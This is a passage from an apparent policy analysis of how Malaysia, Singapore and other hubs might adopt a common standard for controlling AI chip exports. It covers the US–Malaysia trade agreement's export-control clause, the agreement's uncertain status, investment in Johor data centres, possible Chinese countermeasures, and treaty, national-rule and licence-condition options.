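The group's most relevant project is Pax Pass, which Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, announced in June. It is meant to offer members pre-approved processing, cargo verification and AI risk assessment for high-value goods they ship through Panama. This resembles the faster clearance that a common standard could give proven shippers. If the United States extended Pax Pass to Singapore and the verification included serial numbers, it could test part of the standard on real cargo. But the servers bound for Johor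 would still end up in Malaysia, which is outside the group.

Helberg also said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A group that recruits on that basis may be reluctant to ask its members for inspections and penalties.

### What the US–Malaysia trade agreement requires

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) on 26 October 2025. In it, Malaysia makes the most far-reaching promise on export controls of any hub in a published agreement.

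Article 5.2 has four paragraphs. In the first, Malaysia promises to cooperate on sensitive goods through existing multilateral regimes, to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", and to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". To backfill is to sell a customer what American companies may no longer supply. Malaysia is to do this "through its domestic regulatory process". In the second, it promises to cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions" between its nationals and organisations on the Entity List or either of two American sanctions lists. In the third, it agrees to explore a national-security review of foreign investment. Under the fourth, if the United States finds that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when applying its export controls.

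Malaysia's duties are therefore much firmer than its reward. The words "in force" are also ambiguous, because they could mean the controls that existed in October 2025 or whatever controls exist at any time. On the second reading, Malaysia would have to find a way to restrict large rentals to Chinese companies, because BIS now restricts them.

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) gave a milder account in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). It said that Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate on sensitive goods, and that Malaysian law still governs how. The agreement's reference to a domestic process supports the second point. But the ministry left out Malaysia's promise to align, which is still a commitment even if Malaysia carries it out through domestic law.

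Article 2.1 also affects the missing import register. Under it, Malaysia may not use import licensing in a way that restricts American goods, and any licence that officials can refuse must serve an underlying rule and not be unduly burdensome. A registration that every importer receives automatically would probably be acceptable. A licence that officials could refuse would be riskier, although chips made in Taiwan may not count as American goods under this article.

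### Whether the agreement is alive

The US-Malaysia trade agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. They have not yet certified this. The Star reported in January that Malaysia first wanted to define terms such as "sovereignty" and "national interest" (*ART trade deal still under review*, 2026). On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, so Malaysia lost its main reason for signing, which was to limit those tariffs to 19%.

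Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani then said that the agreement was "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* similarly describes a deal that lost its legal foundation in a single ruling. But in March the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) pointed out that neither government had given the formal written notice that would end the agreement. By July Johari was promising to brief members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026), which suggests that ratification was still possible.

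Both sides relied on the agreement in November. On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods and said they could reach 25% if the talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory. Johari answered that Malaysia should still get the 19% ceiling it had been promised, Malaysiakini reported in *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The United States will set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

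As of early December, the agreement is signed but not ratified or in force, and neither side appears to have terminated it. Article 5.2 does not bind Malaysia, but Washington can use the tariff talks to press for its terms. Malaysia exported 101.5 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade sees 10% rise* (2026), or about 305 billion a year at that rate. A tariff of 25% rather than 19% would add about 18 billion ringgit a year in duties, or less if some goods are exempt.

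Tying chip controls to tariffs could make the controls harder to keep. A Malaysian government that tightened its permit rule to get a lower tariff would have less reason to enforce the rule if a court struck down the tariff again.

### Cooperation in November 2026

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working closely with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling, but the specific step it described was its own re-export review. Teoh reported that Anwar said Malaysia would "of course, collaborate" if it received a formal request. Meanwhile, Singapore and the United States were holding their own talks about Megaspeed.

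Johari was in China when he asked Washington to clarify the new rule, according to the Shenzhen dateline of The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Anwar also raised Malaysia's position on chips with Trump on the sidelines of the ASEAN summit in Manila, and with the US secretary of state and trade representative.

The three governments talked, mostly in pairs, but none announced a shared form, a joint register or a deadline for answering requests. No government appears to have proposed a common regional rule on AI chips.

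### Anwar's line on Chinese companies

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept a similar restriction on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

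These remarks concern factories more than data centres. The condition he described is not in the main text of the trade agreement and does not appear to be in the November rule, so its origin is unclear. He also did not say whether Malaysia would object to limits on what Chinese companies may rent.

His reasoning matters more for a common standard. He treated the American condition as a term that investors attach to their own business, and said that if China imposed the same condition, it would be "up to the companies". That position would fit a rule requiring all owners of advanced chips to register them, whatever their nationality, but not a Malaysian law that turned away Chinese tenants.

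### Investment at stake in Malaysia

Mustaffa reported that Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all the investment it approved. Data centres brought in 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021.

The effect of the American rule is easy to overstate. If the nine-month figure covers the same kinds of project as the 95.8 billion ringgit approved in the first half of the year, approvals had already fallen before the rule, from an average of 48 billion in each of the first two quarters to about 28 billion in the third. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also noted that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Bankers described half of financing deals as stalled in mid-November, but the rule may not have been the only cause.

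Access to American chips is still the strongest incentive for Malaysia to cooperate. A data centre without them can't sell AI computing, however much land and electricity it has. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

Chinese customers weaken Malaysia's incentive to adopt a common standard. The industry estimates that they use half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, or about 700 megawatts. Future projects may depend on them just as heavily. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. Chip controls would probably affect data centres that mainly run social media and shopping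 services less, since these need fewer advanced chips and some may qualify for the American exception for recommender systems.

A common standard could reduce Malaysia's risk of losing business by acting alone. If only Malaysia made operators name their large tenants, some Chinese customers would move to Thailand or Indonesia, and Malaysia would lose the business without reducing total remote access. If its neighbours imposed the same duty, those customers would have less reason to move. This would work only if the neighbours enforced the duty, and each would gain customers by enforcing it slowly.

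### Non-alignment and uneven capacity

Six of the eight hubs belong to the Non-Aligned Movement: Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the UAE. Brazil is an observer. Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE are members of BRICS, which includes China and Russia, and Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam became BRICS partner countries in 2025. Governments with these ties can still control chips, but the ties make it politically difficult for them to say they are doing so on behalf of the United States. A standard that covered every country's chips would be easier to defend.

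The hubs also differ widely in their ability to run a shared system. Singapore has experienced customs investigators and a licensing system more than twenty years old. Thailand will not license computer exports until some time in 2027, and Indonesia would have to start with legislation. Waiting for the slowest country could delay the standard by years, but smugglers could switch to that country if the others went ahead without it. The countries that are ready could still start first, and pay for training and software in those that want to join.

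### China's objections and possible countermeasures

China regards American chip controls as an abuse of national security meant to hold back its development, and it objects to other countries' cooperation with them. After BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could breach American rules, China's commerce ministry said that organisations and individuals who helped carry out such measures could be violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. In November 2025 the ministry expressed "grave concerns" to Malaysia about parts of the trade agreement.

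China has a reasonable case. A hub could refuse a Chinese company an H200 that BIS would have approved, and many Chinese tenants in Johor run ordinary commercial services. China can also point out that the United States wrote its chip thresholds without consulting the countries that are supposed to apply them.

China could respond in several ways. Its 2021 blocking rules already allow Chinese companies to sue firms that drop them to comply with foreign rules. It could delay investment approvals, or buy less from a country whose controls it considered too strict. It could also restrict exports of materials. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the measure a month later as part of a truce with Washington. A hub that makes electronics would be vulnerable to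 a similar rule.

Retaliating against a hub would also hurt China. Chinese companies need the computing power in Johor, and punishing Malaysia would push it closer to the United States. China does not appear to have penalised Malaysia for its July 2025 permit rule, although the rule is ambiguous enough that Chinese officials may have seen little to object to.

China's response would depend partly on what the standard required. China requires end-user documents for its own dual-use exports, so it could hardly object in principle to a form identifying a product's end user. It would object much more to a register of Chinese tenants that hubs passed to Washington. Chinese companies could also face a legal conflict, because China's Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval. Hubs could reduce the problem by keeping tenant records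 at home and answering specific requests, instead of sending all of them to the United States.

### A treaty, parallel rules or American licence conditions

Governments could adopt the standard by treaty, or each could write matching rules into its own law. The United States could instead impose it through conditions on its export licences.

| | Treaty | Parallel national rules | American licence conditions |
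|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably several years | Perhaps one to two years for the first countries | Weeks or months |
| Legitimacy | High, because each country consents formally | Fairly high, because each country passes its own rules | Low in most hubs |
| Durability | Hard to leave, but also hard to update | Easy to update, but countries can drift apart | Lasts as long as American policy and the lead of American chips |
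| Taiwan | Difficult to include | Can take part | Covered |
| Chips covered | Any that the parties choose | Any that the template includes | Those under American jurisdiction |

A treaty would be the strongest form of commitment. It could oblige each country to answer requests and to make false entries a crime, and a new government could not quickly abandon it. But treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. ASEAN and its trading partners, including China, took eight years to negotiate the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2020. The US–Malaysia agreement has only two parties and is still unratified after thirteen months. A treaty would also have to leave the chip thresholds to an annex that officials could revise, because thresholds fixed in the main text would be out of date before the treaty took effect.

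BIS could use American licence conditions to require every supplier to record serial numbers, name the end user's parent company and file the same statement with the hub's authorities. Honest companies would comply quickly because they need the chips. But a licence binds only the companies that use it, and it gives the hub's customs officers no new powers. American companies that are exempt from the licence would need a separate reporting duty, and a smuggler might obtain a licence by naming a false end user and then ignore its conditions.

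These conditions could also disappear quickly. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. A hub that built its customs system around American licences would have to rebuild it after each such change. The conditions would also matter less if Huawei or another non-American supplier began selling competitive chips abroad in large numbers.

Parallel national rules look like the most practical route. Malaysia has copied the American thresholds without a treaty, and Taiwan could use the same form as Singapore without a dispute over its status. The United States could encourage such rules as it did with quantum computers in 2024, by offering easier licensing to countries with equivalent rules. Singapore's request for "trusted access" suggests that it would be interested. The offer would also replace Washington's vague threat against countries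 that tolerate evasion with a requirement that governments could meet.

The danger is that countries adopt the same rules but enforce them differently. One might inspect data centres every month, while another might never inspect a shipment. Governments dealt with a similar problem in money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. Countries write its recommendations, which are not a treaty, into national law. Experts from other countries assess the results, and the FATF publishes a "grey list" of places with serious weaknesses. All eight hubs, including Taiwan, belong to the FATF or one of its regional partner bodies.

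The listings seem to have an effect. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of a country's GDP on average. The UAE was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it. Unlike the American list of five countries, the FATF's list comes with a published plan of what each country has to fix.

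A similar review for AI chips could start small, with Taiwanese, Singaporean and Malaysian officials testing a sample of each other's records once a year. The governments would first have to decide whether American officials could take part. If American officials joined, Singapore would have to explain how the arrangement fits its policy of not enforcing American controls. Without them, BIS might refuse to ease licensing on the strength of a good review, and the hubs would lose much of their incentive to hold one.
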